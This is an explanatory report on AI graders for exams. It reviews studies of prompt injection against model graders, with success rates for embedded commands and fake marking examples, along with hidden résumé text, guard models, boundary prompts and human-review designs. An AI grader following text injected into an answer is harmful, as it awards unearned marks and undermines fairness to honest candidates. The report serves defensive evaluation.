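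Li and colleagues counted any rise as a success, however small. On the essays, fake examples raised the mark GPT-5 mini gave in 92% of cases, but the average gain was only 13% of the scale, or about 0.4 marks out of 3. Hand-written commands raised Llama's marks by an average of between 40% and 83% of the scale. If an examination marks answers only as right or wrong, a small rise matters only when it changes the result from wrong to right, so 56.9% is not the share of wrong answers that would pass.

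Stronger models resisted injections better in a test at the Wharton School. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 grading trials on student essays and research papers. Simple injections raised marks by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and by nearly 20 points for the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Pro was the least resistant of the three, and some long injections raised its marks on the research papers by more than 10 points.

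The findings of the two studies conflict less than their headline figures do. The Wharton team measured the average size of the gain, whereas the Michigan team measured how often any gain occurred. Four of Michigan's five graders were also small or low-cost models. The Wharton team didn't test fake marking examples, the only kind of attack that regularly worked on Claude.

An answer can manipulate even a fairly large model that has no protection. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, added a single command to each of 100 essays from a trial run of an Estonian national examination. GPT-4.1 raised the mark of every essay, by an average of 6.43 points out of 27 and by as many as 16.

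### Have real students tried it?

The best-documented case comes from a 2024 course on generative AI at National Taiwan University, where GPT-4 marked six of the assignments for 1,028 students (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator*). In a survey at the end of the course, 47% of students said they had tried to manipulate the grader.

The course didn't forbid this. Students knew the grader's prompt, could run the grader about 80 times per assignment, and submitted whichever result they liked best. A supervised medical examination offers none of these opportunities, so the 47% is a poor forecast for one. Attempts were also more common among electrical engineering and computer science students (51%) than among liberal arts students (27%).

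Hiring gives a better idea of how many people try to manipulate a model when something is at stake and nobody has invited them to. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden injected text in about 1% of roughly 200,000 real résumés. The numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, according to a Duke University article, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026). The researchers didn't test whether the hidden text worked, and some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained the text.

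More than 90% of the injected texts in the résumés contained no explicit instruction. A filter that looks only for explicit instructions would therefore miss most of them. No comparable count seems to exist for medical examinations.

### Protective instructions

The cheapest defence is to tell the grader, in its own prompt, not to follow instructions in the student's answer. Li and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, separately and together:

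- a boundary before the answer, which defines everything between two markers as untrusted text from the student and never as an instruction
- a warning after the answer, which lists common tricks and tells the grader to disregard them
- a final rule at the end of the prompt, which allows only the official rubric and marks within the valid range

The protective instructions changed the marks of genuine answers by less than 1%, but attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time on average against every grader except Claude. Hand-written commands raised 84% to 91% of Gemini 3 Flash's marks without protection, depending on the subject, and still raised 56% with it. Fake examples succeeded about 84% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with or without protection.

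Something similar happened in the Taiwanese course. The grader's prompt included a warning after the student's submission, but many students manipulated the grader anyway. The teachers then improved their prompts, but students still reported that the grader on the last assignment was easy to manipulate.

Li and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-4B, the boundary suppressed injected commands better than the other two instructions did. They measured this through attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of the text. The boundary reduced attention to the injected command by 54.5%, compared with 28% for the warning and 32% for the final rule. The final rule itself received more attention than the boundary did, so the later instructions' weaker effect wasn't simply due to a lack of attention to them.

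The order of the text may explain this. In a model of this kind, the computation for each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. A boundary placed before the student's words can therefore affect how the model processes them, while a warning placed afterwards can only counteract the effect of the command, which the model has already processed.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The three instructions differ in wording as well as position, and moving the same sentence would have been a cleaner test. The comparison also covers only one small model and hand-written commands, and attention is an imperfect guide to what determines a mark. Still, an examination board loses nothing by putting the boundary first. The boundary markers should be hard to guess, because a student who knew them could imitate them.

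A boundary in the prompt still leaves the student's text in the same stream as the instructions. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested a stronger separation for résumé screening, sending the applicant's text and the instructions through separate channels. This alone stopped every simulated attack, while a full set of filters without it let 16.7% through. The résumés and attacks were synthetic, so the perfect result may not carry over to real examinations.

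### Guard models

A separate model, called a guard model, can screen for prompt injection by checking the answer before grading or the grader's explanation afterwards. Checking the explanation is useful because, in the Michigan experiments, the grader's explanations for wrongly raised marks often mentioned following a new instruction.

The output of a grader that resists an injection seldom mentions the attempt. Wanjura and colleagues found such a mention in only 1.4% of trials with the stronger models. An examination board that wants to know about attempts therefore has to look for them separately.

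The table shows the share of injected answers that the two best guards in the Michigan study detected. PIGuard is a model made to detect prompt injection, and OSS-Guard checks text against a written policy.

| Kind of injected text | PIGuard | OSS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Commands written by hand | 94% | 96% |
| Commands refined by a language model | 88% | 6.5% |
| Fake marking examples | 78% | 3.3% |

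Both guards recognise familiar commands, but OSS-Guard misses nearly everything else. Li and colleagues attribute this to training on conventional attacks, which fake examples don't resemble. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes commands, which filters can recognise by typical markers, from other manipulation, which must be detected by comparing several models' verdicts.

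PIGuard's detection rate also varied widely between subjects. It found all the hand-written commands in three of the four sets of questions but only about 75% of those in the essays. On general science questions, it found only 51% of the fake examples.

OSS-Guard's results depended heavily on its policy. On the chemistry questions, with GPT-5 mini as the grader, one version of the policy caught all the hand-written commands but only 2% of the refined ones. Another version caught 71% and 63%. But the second version also flagged about 9% of honest answers, compared with 3% for the first. (The rates for honest answers follow from the published accuracy and recall.)

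PIGuard rarely flags honest answers, but when few students cheat, even rare false alarms can make up a large share of its flags. In its test on hand-written commands, half of the answers contained injected text and 99.6% of the flags were right, which implies about 4 false alarms per 1,000 honest answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examination answers contain such commands, the same 1% as in the résumés. PIGuard would catch about 94 of them and flag about 40 honest answers, so about three in ten flags would be wrong. On the study's college short answers, the false alarm rate was as high as 1.4% in one test, which would make most of the flags in this example wrong.

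Li and colleagues also compared how often attacks still raised a mark with protective instructions and with PIGuard. Each cell shows the attack success rate with protective instructions, followed by the rate with PIGuard.

| Grader | Commands written by hand | Refined commands | Fake examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% / 6% | 41% / 3% | 73% / 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% / 22% | 18% / 17% | 56% / 23% |
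| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% / 1% | 4% / under 1% | 40% / 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% / 4% | 26% / 6% | 84% / 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% / 7% | 20% / 11% | 73% / 18% |

PIGuard did better in every comparison, but the calculation favours it. The researchers assumed every flagged answer would get back the mark it had received without the injected text. They knew that mark because they had added the text themselves. An examination board has only the manipulated answer, so it would have to remove the injected text and mark the rest again, or give the answer to a human. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this would add costs.

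Gemini's 22% success rate for hand-written commands is also puzzling, since PIGuard missed only about 6% of them. If every flagged answer got its original mark back, missed attacks can't explain all of the higher marks. Some may come from ordinary variation between two markings of the same answer, which could also have inflated other success rates in the study.

After grading, the Taiwanese teachers gave GPT-4 the submission, the original evaluation and the marking criteria, and asked whether the student had tried to manipulate the grader. On one assignment it flagged about 44% of students, the same share who admitted trying. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 flagged the right students. The teachers left the marks unchanged because they hadn't announced the check, and they worried that publishing the check's prompt would help students manipulate both the grader and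 the checker.

### Simple limits that need no second model

Short-answer exams can also limit what students can submit. A long series of fake marking examples won't fit into a box that accepts only a few dozen words. A length limit should also weaken commands, since long injections had more than twice the effect of single-sentence injections on the stronger models in the Wharton test. If the box accepts only plain text, a student can't easily hide a command from a human who reads the answer.

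Marking each answer in a separate request prevents one student's text from affecting another's mark. *When AI Is Fooled* (2025) examines the case where a teacher instead uploads a whole class's answers into one conversation. The researchers expected injected text to have a stronger effect there, because it stays in the conversation while the model marks the other students' answers.

An ordinary program should also check that the mark is possible. In the Taiwanese course, one submission received 94 points out of 10 in all 20 test runs. The program that extracted the marks could have rejected that mark.

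### Do the newest models still fall for it?

Direct appeals to the grader now rarely work on the strongest models. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had models choose the better of two responses and inserted a note to the evaluator in the worse one. All the models had instructions to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed 2.3% of the correct choices made by GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and 0.4% of those made by Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. It reversed 77.3% of those made by the small model Qwen3.5-4B.

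Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present. Subramanian suggests that the model treated the note as evidence against the response containing it. That inference was always correct in this test because only the worse response contained a note.

An accurate model can still be easy to manipulate. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities instead of writing text, and the note reversed between 0% and 49% of their correct choices, depending on the model. The most vulnerable, Mercury-Decide, was among the most accurate without the note. An examination board would therefore have to test the particular model it plans to use.

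These results don't show that protective instructions are now sufficient. Subramanian didn't report the same test without the instruction, so the resistance may come mostly from the models themselves. Choosing between two responses also differs from marking one medical answer, and the test didn't include fake marking examples.

### If the model only checks another grader's marks

In all these grading experiments, the language model set the mark itself. None of them tested a second-line check, in which the model re-examines answers that a similarity-based grader has already marked, and the risk there would be different.

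An injected answer would first have to pass the similarity-based grader. Suppose a student adds a command to the answer "Guillain-Barré syndrome, myasthenia gravis". The extra words are unlike anything in the pool of marked answers, so they may push the similarity below ACTA's threshold of 0.95 and send the answer to a human, who would see the command. But the right diagnosis may keep the answer close to the correct ones, as seems to happen with many mixed answers. How often injected answers would pass is unknown.

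A successful injection would also do less damage if the check could only withdraw credit, because the student would just keep the mark that ACTA had already given. If the check could also award credit that ACTA had not given, a student could use an injection to get a wrong answer marked correct, as with a model that grades alone.

A guard model would be easier to use in this arrangement, because the examination already has humans who mark the answers that ACTA can't. They could mark the flagged answers too, so nobody would have to reconstruct an original mark. An honest student whose answer was flagged by mistake would still get a fair mark.

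## What does a language model add behind a similarity-based grader?

A language model placed behind ACTA would probably stop nearly all the mixed answers that ACTA accepts. But at GPT-4's measured error rates, it would also reject several times as many correct answers from honest students, so it is better suited to choosing which answers a human should read than to changing marks by itself. Training ACTA on gamed answers gives much of the same protection and seems to harm fewer honest students.

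These are estimates, because nobody appears to have published a test of the two graders together. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tested ACTA and GPT-4 separately.

### Three ways to use the model

An examination board could let the model replace ACTA and mark every answer. It could keep ACTA and give the model a veto, so that the model re-marks only the answers ACTA accepted and can only withdraw credit. Or it could have the model send doubtful answers to a human, who decides the mark.

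Let *A* be 1 if ACTA accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it, and let *M* be the language model's verdict in the same form. The mark is then:

- replacement: mark = M
- veto: mark = A × M
- human review: mark = A if the model raises no doubt, and otherwise the human's mark

A student who adds a command to an answer is trying to make *M* equal 1. If that works, the student earns the mark under replacement, whatever else the answer contains. Under a veto, the mark is A × 1 = A, the same as ACTA would have given without the check. Under human review, the manipulated model does not flag the answer, so the result is again *A*.

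This limit holds no matter how often injections work. In the test by Karjus and colleagues, a single command raised the mark of every essay. If a model replaced ACTA and a command worked that well on it, any student who knew the command could get full marks without knowing any medicine. If the model ran behind ACTA instead, a student who added the command to a mixed answer would succeed only about 44% of the time, unless the extra words brought the answer closer to a correct one.

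The protection is only as good as ACTA. If a board trusted the check enough to lower ACTA's similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.65 to save human marking, a student who manipulated the model would get ACTA's more lenient verdict.

A veto also does not help students whose correct answers ACTA rejected. The model could refer those answers to a human, who would decide the mark. This would keep the protection, because an injected command could waste the marker's time but could not award credit.

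### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose an exam produces 10,000 answers, 200 mixed and 9,800 genuine. If 65% of the genuine answers are correct, as in the data of Suen and colleagues, 6,370 deserve credit. ACTA would accept 87 of the 200 mixed answers at its measured rate.

GPT-4 accepted 1 mixed answer in 100, so it should accept about 2 of these 200. Even if both are among the 87 that fooled ACTA, GPT-4 would catch the other 85. But it also denied credit to about 1 in 13 correct genuine answers, so it would wrongly flag about 490 here. Only 15% of the roughly 575 flags would be on gamed answers.

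If there are 20 mixed answers instead of 200, ACTA accepts about 9 and the check stops nearly all of them. The check still flags about 500 correct genuine answers, so less than 2% of its flags are on gamed ones.

The check would also catch some wrong answers that weren't gamed. ACTA's F1 on genuine answers implies about 200 errors among the 9,800. The paper doesn't report how many of these were wrong answers that ACTA accepted, but if half were, GPT-4 would flag about 94 of them. That would raise the total to about 670 flags and lower the share of flagged answers that are gamed to 13%.

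The table compares the arrangements under these assumptions and the further assumption that the human reviewers make no mistakes. It leaves out the answers that ACTA already passes to humans.

| Arrangement | Mixed answers accepted | Correct genuine answers denied credit | Wrong genuine answers accepted | Extra answers for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTA alone | 87 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4 replaces ACTA | 2 | 490 | 200 | 0 |
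| GPT-4 has an automatic veto | 2 | up to 590 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 sends its flags to a human | 2 | 100 | 6 | 670 |

An automatic veto roughly doubles the number of wrong marks, from about 290 to about 600. Human review cuts it to about 110.

The estimate of 490 wrongly flagged answers is the least certain number here, because it rests on five errors in GPT-4's test. The true figure could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,080. Of the 85 gamed lists and the wrongly flagged answers combined, the gamed lists would then make up between 35% and 7%. The estimate that the check stops 85 gamed lists is more certain. Even if GPT-4 accepts 5.4% of mixed answers, the upper end of its interval, and all of those also fool ACTA, the check would still stop 76.

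The overlap between the two graders' errors is also unknown. Both might accept a wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one, in which case the check would catch fewer than 94 honest mistakes. If GPT-4 tends to reject the same correct answers as ACTA, a veto would do less additional harm than the table suggests.

### Why a flag shouldn't carry an automatic penalty

An automatic veto would take a mark from about 490 students' correct answers to stop 85 lists and perhaps 94 honest mistakes from gaining one. Treating each flag as evidence of cheating would be worse, because more than five in six flags would be on honest answers. With only 20 mixed answers, more than 98 in 100 flags would be on honest answers.

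A newer model may reject far fewer correct answers. For at least half of its flags in the first example to be on gamed answers, it could reject at most about one correct answer in 75 and flag no honest mistakes. With 20 mixed answers, the limit would be about one in 700.

A board could reduce the false alarms by asking the model only whether an answer offers competing diagnoses. GPT-4 rejected honest answers partly because of misspellings and small differences in detail, which are irrelevant to that question. If the model flagged one correct answer in 200 (an invented rate) and still caught 85 lists, about 73% of its flags would be on gamed answers. But this check would miss summaries and words copied from the stem.

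The board could also skip answers that exactly match one already marked correct by humans. In Suen and colleagues' second dataset, only 5,696 of the 12,508 answers were distinct, so more than half repeated another answer word for word. A list that a student makes up during the exam is unlikely to match a credited answer exactly. This rule would reduce model calls at least as much as false alarms, because the answers GPT-4 wrongly rejects are probably the unusual ones.

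### Which answers should a human read?

The 670 flags would roughly triple the number of answers that humans read. ACTA left an average of 89 of about 2,500 genuine answers to humans over five splits of the data. At that rate, humans would read about 350 of the 9,800 answers here without the flags. Grouping identical answers would reduce the work, since one decision could settle each group.

In this arrangement, a human reads an answer when two graders disagree about it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater*, using an examination in which medical students interview actors playing patients. An examiner and the language model DeepSeek independently scored 8,405 checklist items and agreed on 89.5% of them. Three experts then marked the 882 disputed items. They also checked 752 items on which the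 examiner and the model had agreed and confirmed 99.1% of those scores, so the examiner and the model shared few errors.

The study shows that a board can't decide in advance which grader to believe. However, the study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its first grader was a human examiner. When the experts reached a majority, they sided with the language model on 65.5% of the disputed items and with the examiner on 27.9%. By contrast, in the example with 200 mixed answers, GPT-4 would be right in only about 27% of its disagreements with ACTA.

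A board can also use a model's confidence to choose answers for review. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three measures of confidence across seven models. Asking the model to state its confidence worked best. Having it mark the same answer repeatedly and counting the votes was 38% worse and cost five times as much. Confidence was usually high on all three measures, so a board would have to set its threshold from real data rather than assume that "90% confident" means right nine times in ten.

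Selecting answers by confidence can leave humans with a lot to read. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) corrected their model's confidence to match how often the model was right, and sent uncertain answers to humans. On three sets of short answers, the system automatically marked 35% to 65% at what the researchers consider expert quality. At those rates, humans would read 3,500 to 6,500 of every 10,000 answers.

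The method for setting the threshold matters too. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system that chose the threshold with the highest value of Youden's index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For a gaming check, sensitivity is the share of gamed answers it flags, and specificity is the share of honest correct answers it leaves alone. Youden's index is their sum minus 1, which for GPT-4 is 0.99 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. The index is the same whether there are 200 mixed answers or 20, although with 20 nearly all the flags are false alarms. A board that expects little gaming should choose its threshold by the number of false alarms it can handle.

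A confidence measure may also fail to flag any gamed answers. ACTA measures confidence by its similarity score, so if the NBME test used ACTA's usual threshold, every mixed answer it accepted counted as high-confidence. A second grader that works differently is more likely to catch such errors.

### What happened when Texas sent answers to humans

Texas has used human review on a large scale. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers to reading and writing questions. A scoring engine trained on human marks scored all of them, and humans then marked 28.2% of them without seeing the engine's score. When a human marked an answer, that score was final.

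Humans received a random sample of about 10% of answers, the answers on which the engine was least confident, and those with certain warning signs. The low-confidence group was supposed to be a tenth of all answers but came to about 16%, because the agency had retrained the engine on fresh answers during the test period and an answer went to a human if either version flagged it as doubtful. A board that updates its check in the middle of an examination should expect a similar increase.

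Some warning signs were much more reliable than others. When the engine flagged an answer because it contained too few familiar words, expert markers gave it no credit 97% to 100% of the time. The agency is considering whether to stop sending these answers to humans. The engine also flagged essays when its own scores looked unusual, such as a high score for a very short essay. Experts gave these essays zero for their ideas only 8% to 48% of the time, depending on the question.

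An automatic zero might be defensible for a flag that experts almost always uphold, but GPT-4's flags in the example are far less reliable than that. A board could start by sending every flag to a human, record how often the human withdraws credit, and give automatic zeros only for the kinds of flag that humans almost always uphold.

If both graders accept a new kind of gamed answer, it won't be flagged, and a human will see it only if it is in the random sample.

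### Training ACTA on gamed answers instead

The main alternative to a second grader is adversarial training, which Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tested in two experiments. In one, they trained ACTA on 70% of the simulated answers of all three kinds and tested it on the rest. In the other, they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, to see whether the defence works against kinds of gaming that were not in the training data.

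| Kind of gamed answer | No adversarial training | This kind included in training | This kind left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the stem | 0.061 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Case summary | 0.189 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Mixed answer | 0.435 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

In the example, ACTA would accept about 8 of the 200 mixed answers after training on such lists, instead of 87. Even if it had trained only on stem words and summaries, it would accept about 13. If GPT-4 then re-marked the accepted answers, it could stop at most 8 to 13 lists and would still flag about 490 correct answers. Adversarial training therefore removes most of the reason for using GPT-4 against lists.

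Two mechanisms probably contribute. The training penalises the network for placing lists close to correct answers, so containing the word "bronchiectasis" is no longer enough to place a list near them. The simulated answers presumably also join the pool that ACTA searches, so a new list's nearest neighbour may be a rejected list. Answers that use a kind of gaming left out of training have no such neighbours, which fits the higher rates in the last column.

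The defence didn't carry over to stem words, where training on summaries and lists slightly raised the false positive rate, from 0.061 to 0.067. The researchers write that including mixed answers in training markedly improved results on both of the other kinds, but their table shows the opposite for stem words. It may be easier to learn from random-word answers that a text full of medical terms can be wrong than to learn from well-formed summaries that random words are wrong.

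The low rates in the middle column may make the method look better than it is. The test answers came from the same programs and the same 71 questions as the training answers, and many are probably close variants of them. The researchers see signs of overfitting, meaning that the network fits its training examples too closely. Real students might write lists that look different from these.

Honest students seem to lose little, since F1 on genuine answers was 0.98 in the experiment with unseen kinds of gamed answers, compared with 0.9845 before. But the rounded figure could be as low as 0.975, which would mean about 120 more errors on 9,800 answers. That would be more than the number of mixed answers the training stops in the example, so a board should ask for the exact figure. It should also look at honest answers that resemble gamed ones, because gamed answers made up about 30% of the training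 data in the first experiment, far more than any real examination is likely to contain.

Preparing the gamed answers should take little effort. The examiner has the stem and the correct answers in advance, so a program can generate stem-word answers and lists, and a language model can write the summaries. A human should check that none of the gamed answers is correct.

### Do several embedding models work better than one?

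Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also combined ACTA with four other networks, ClinicalBERT, BioBERT, SciBERT and BlueBERT, which had learned from medical or scientific text. They combined the five in two ways. A majority vote accepts an answer if at least three networks do. Ridge regression instead learns a weight *w* for each network's output *x*, choosing the weights that minimise

Σ (y − Σ w·x)² + λ Σ w²

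Here *y* is the correct mark, and the outer sum runs over the training answers. The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the result from depending too heavily on one network, and λ sets how strong that penalty is.

| Kind of gamed answer | Seen in training: ACTA / vote / ridge | Not seen in training: ACTA / vote / ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the stem | 0.017 / 0.015 / 0.014 | 0.067 / 0.053 / 0.040 |
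| Case summary | 0.036 / 0.029 / 0.029 | 0.040 / 0.033 / 0.029 |
| Mixed answer | 0.041 / 0.035 / 0.035 | 0.067 / 0.076 / 0.068 |

Ridge regression lowered the false positive rate most clearly on stem words that were not in the training data, from 0.067 to 0.040. If the researchers used all 14,657 of these answers, about 400 fewer were accepted. For mixed answers that were in the training data, the rate fell from 0.041 to 0.035, a difference of about one list.

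On unseen mixed answers, neither combination did better than ACTA alone, although the paper's text says combining improved results for every kind. The other four networks had false positive rates of 0.080 to 0.093 on these answers, so they could add little.

The five networks also tend to make the same mistakes. If each accepted 4% of mixed answers independently of the others, a majority would accept the same answer only about 0.06% of the time, but the majority vote accepted 3.5%. These shared errors are the best argument for using a language model as the second grader, since it doesn't compare embeddings and may fail on different answers. GPT-4 did best on the kind of gaming that ACTA handled worst, but measuring how much their errors overlap would require testing both graders on the same answers.

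### Detectors built for one kind of gaming

A board that wants to identify who is gaming, as well as mark correctly, could train a separate detector. Samant and colleagues describe AuDITR, a Pearson detector that looks for passages in an essay that nearly match known templates or the wording of the question. It calculates six quantities from these matches, such as the share of the essay that matches neither. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses these quantities to classify the essay as heavily templated or not.

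An examiner can see which passages matched, and those passages are better evidence than a language model's rationale. Staff can also add new templates to the list without retraining the detector, but they have to keep doing so because candidates change their templates after each update.

Pearson at first used such detectors to penalize answers automatically. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) reports that from 2022 an answer with a high enough gaming score received zero. Before using the essay detector, Pearson had two people judge 2,000 essays. They agreed on 1,530, and among these the detector flagged 16 that both people had passed. Staff examined the 16, found large amounts of known template text, and decided that the flags were correct.

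This evidence is stronger than any for GPT-4's flags, but it leaves out the 470 essays on which the two people disagreed, where false accusations are most likely. The staff also seem to have known that the detector had flagged the 16 they reviewed.

In 2024, Pearson added human markers for two speaking tasks and gave them the detector's finding as one of three labels, from "little to no evidence of gaming" to "significant evidence". Hughes and Clesham explain that people agree on whether a response is gamed only about 80% of the time, which limits how far a detector trained on their judgements can responsibly be used without human review. Human markers could receive a language model's flag as one of the same three labels.

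A simple program could measure how much of a short medical answer comes from the stem, which would help where GPT-4 did worst. Texas automatically gives an essay a zero when at least 80% of its text exactly matches the reading passage, the question or the directions. The same rule would be unsafe for a three-word answer, because a correct answer may use words from the case. A program could still send such answers to a human.

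### Cost and delay

Human marking is usually the main expense. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 after it introduced automated scoring. The Austin Chronicle instead reported a cut of almost 10,000 from about 15,000 scorers, and a net saving of about $9.8 million. Both reports put the reduction in scorers at about two thirds, even though humans still marked more than a quarter of the answers in the language tests.

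Human review doesn't have to delay results much. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, a machine and a person now mark the content of answers to seven of the test's 22 question types, and if their marks differ, a second person decides. Almost all candidates still get their results within two days. Pearson has a permanent team of markers for a test it runs continuously, so an examination board that hires doctors once a semester might take longer.

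A language model adds a charge for every answer it reads. If it ran after ACTA, it would read only the answers ACTA accepted, about 6,500 of the 10,000 in the example, and fewer if the board skips exact matches. Adversarial training costs more before the examination but adds almost nothing per answer afterwards. Combining five networks means running all five on every answer.

Regulation may rule out some of these options. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson confirms that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark breaks Ofqual's rules. That excludes replacement, and presumably also an automatic veto behind ACTA, since no human takes part in either. Williamson considers AI promising for quality assurance, where people remain responsible for the marks.

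Adversarial training is the best first step for a board that already has a grader like ACTA and plenty of marked answers. A language model that flags suspicious answers for human markers is worth adding if the board expects kinds of gaming it can't simulate in advance and has enough markers to check the flagged answers. A purpose-built detector makes sense when many candidates use the same recognisable trick, as in English tests. Replacing the grader is easiest to justify for practice tests on new questions, where there are no marked answers and a wrong mark does little harm.

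## How should such a check be tested before it is relied on?

An examination board should test a language-model check with the prompt, model version and type of question it plans to use. The test needs several hundred gamed answers of each kind and a separate set of honest answers that are easy to mistake for bad ones. The published tests on medical answers are much smaller.

### Measuring how much a strategy pays

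The basic method is older than language-model graders. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a framework for assessing the risk of gaming before a scoring system goes into use, and tried it on open-source programs that score short answers. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, a patent of the American testing organisation ETS, spell out a procedure. The tester has the grader score a set of genuine answers, changes each answer according to a gaming strategy, and has the grader score the new versions. The average change is the score lift:

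lift = (1/N) · Σ [Score(s(Rᵢ)) − Score(Rᵢ)]

Here *Rᵢ* is a genuine answer, *s* is the strategy and *N* is the number of answers.

The patent reports results for three scoring engines on ten questions. The inventors repeated answers up to twice, added up to 30 words from the question, added up to 30 academic-sounding words, and combined these changes. On four of the questions, the best combination raised one engine's average score by more than 1 point. Repeating the answer twice raised that engine's scores by only 0.18 points on average, so a test of repetition alone would have made the engine look much safer.

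The lift can be misleading when answers are marked only right or wrong. Suppose a grader accepts the six right answers in a set of ten and rejects the four wrong ones, and someone then adds words from the stem to all ten. If the grader now accepts two of the wrong answers but rejects two of the right ones, the average score is still 0.6 and the lift is zero. Yet a student who doesn't know the answer now has an even chance of getting the mark. Calculating the lift for the four wrong answers alone gives 0.5 and reveals the problem.

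Mixed answers, which add a wrong diagnosis to a right one, need another correction. Under NBME's rule, they should lose the mark. A grader that accepts them all has a lift of zero on answers that were right to begin with, so it looks perfectly resistant to gaming. The board should therefore compare each mark with the mark the new version deserves. For gamed answers, this comparison gives the false positive rate.

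The lift in score is more useful on a finer scale. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* applied the method to a scoring system built on GPT-5-generation models, using 545 answers to 30 questions about handling situations at work or in study. Adding a restatement of the scenario barely changed the average score, from 3.11 to 3.12 out of 5. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised it to 3.28. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, so an independent repeat would be useful.

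Scores in their off-topic test also depended on which bad answers were used. Answers to a question about a different skill averaged 1.69, while answers to another question about the same skill averaged 2.38. A medical board should likewise test its check with diagnoses from similar cases, which are harder to reject than diagnoses from unrelated ones.

### Simulated answers and real ones

Simulated answers are easy to produce, and the tester knows which ones are gamed. The NBME team's program produced about 11,700 mixed answers, far more than the team used. But real test takers may behave differently, and Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues plan to simulate attacks closer to human behaviour.

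Hughes and Clesham report that Pearson staff could trace every essay template in their collection to a test-preparation website or a forum. A medical board could also collect real examples by searching such sites and reviewing strange answers from past examinations. It could also invite students to a practice examination and reward them for getting marks they don't deserve. Volunteers with nothing at stake may behave differently from real candidates, but they would probably think of tricks that a program sampling words from the stem would not produce.

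Real examples go out of date. After Pearson introduced its detector, Samant and colleagues noticed that online videos increasingly told candidates a template alone would not earn a high score. The board should also keep its labelled answers. Samant and colleagues could not report how well markers had agreed on their three-level labels, because the original data had been lost as a result of the company's retention policy.

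Someone has to decide which real answers count as gamed. Pearson's two readings of 4,000 essays agreed 77% of the time, but given how often each reading found a template, they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.446 out of a possible 1. Hughes and Clesham describe gaming as a spectrum and note that some candidates have merely followed bad advice about what the scoring system rewards.

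For short medical answers, markers could record whether the answer names a diagnosis, whether it names competing ones, and whether all its words come from the question stem, instead of judging whether the student was trying to cheat. Two markers should agree on these points much more often than on intent.

Human suspicion is a poor standard for testing such a check. In the 2023 study that inserted adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers, four experienced graders read 30 untouched answers and three others read the manipulated versions. All seven knew that some answers might have been manipulated. The graders of the untouched answers wanted to act on a suspicion of cheating in 14 of 120 judgements, while the graders of the manipulated answers wanted to do so in only 5 of 90. Within each group, the graders barely agreed on which answers were suspicious, and those who read untouched answers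 tended to suspect wrong or badly written ones. Seven graders are too few to rule out a small effect, and some gaming, such as listing four diagnoses, is easier to notice than an extra adverb. But a board that scored its check against unaided suspicion could favour a check that flags weak writers.

### How many answers are enough?

ACTA accepted 4.1% of mixed answers after adversarial training, and GPT-4 accepted 1%. To find out whether such a difference is real, a board needs enough answers in each test. The usual formula is:

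n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, which is called the test's power. With *p₁* = 0.041 and *p₂* = 0.01, *n* is about 400 for each grader. A common correction for small numbers of errors raises *n* to about 470.

By the same formula, the NBME comparison had only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference, with 100 lists for GPT-4 and about 175 for trained ACTA.

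Testing both graders on the same lists is better than using separate ones. About 250 lists are enough if every list that fools GPT-4 also fools ACTA, but about 400 are still needed if the two graders' errors are unrelated. The shared test also shows how often both graders accept the same list, which largely determines how useful one is as a second check after the other.

A second-line check receives only the answers that the first grader accepted, and these may be unusually convincing. Collecting 400 mixed answers that undefended ACTA accepts would take about 920 lists. After ACTA is adversarially trained, it would take about 9,800 lists, which is most of what the NBME program produced.

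These numbers assume that every answer is independent, but answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If there are *m* answers per question and the correlation between them is ρ, then *n* answers are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

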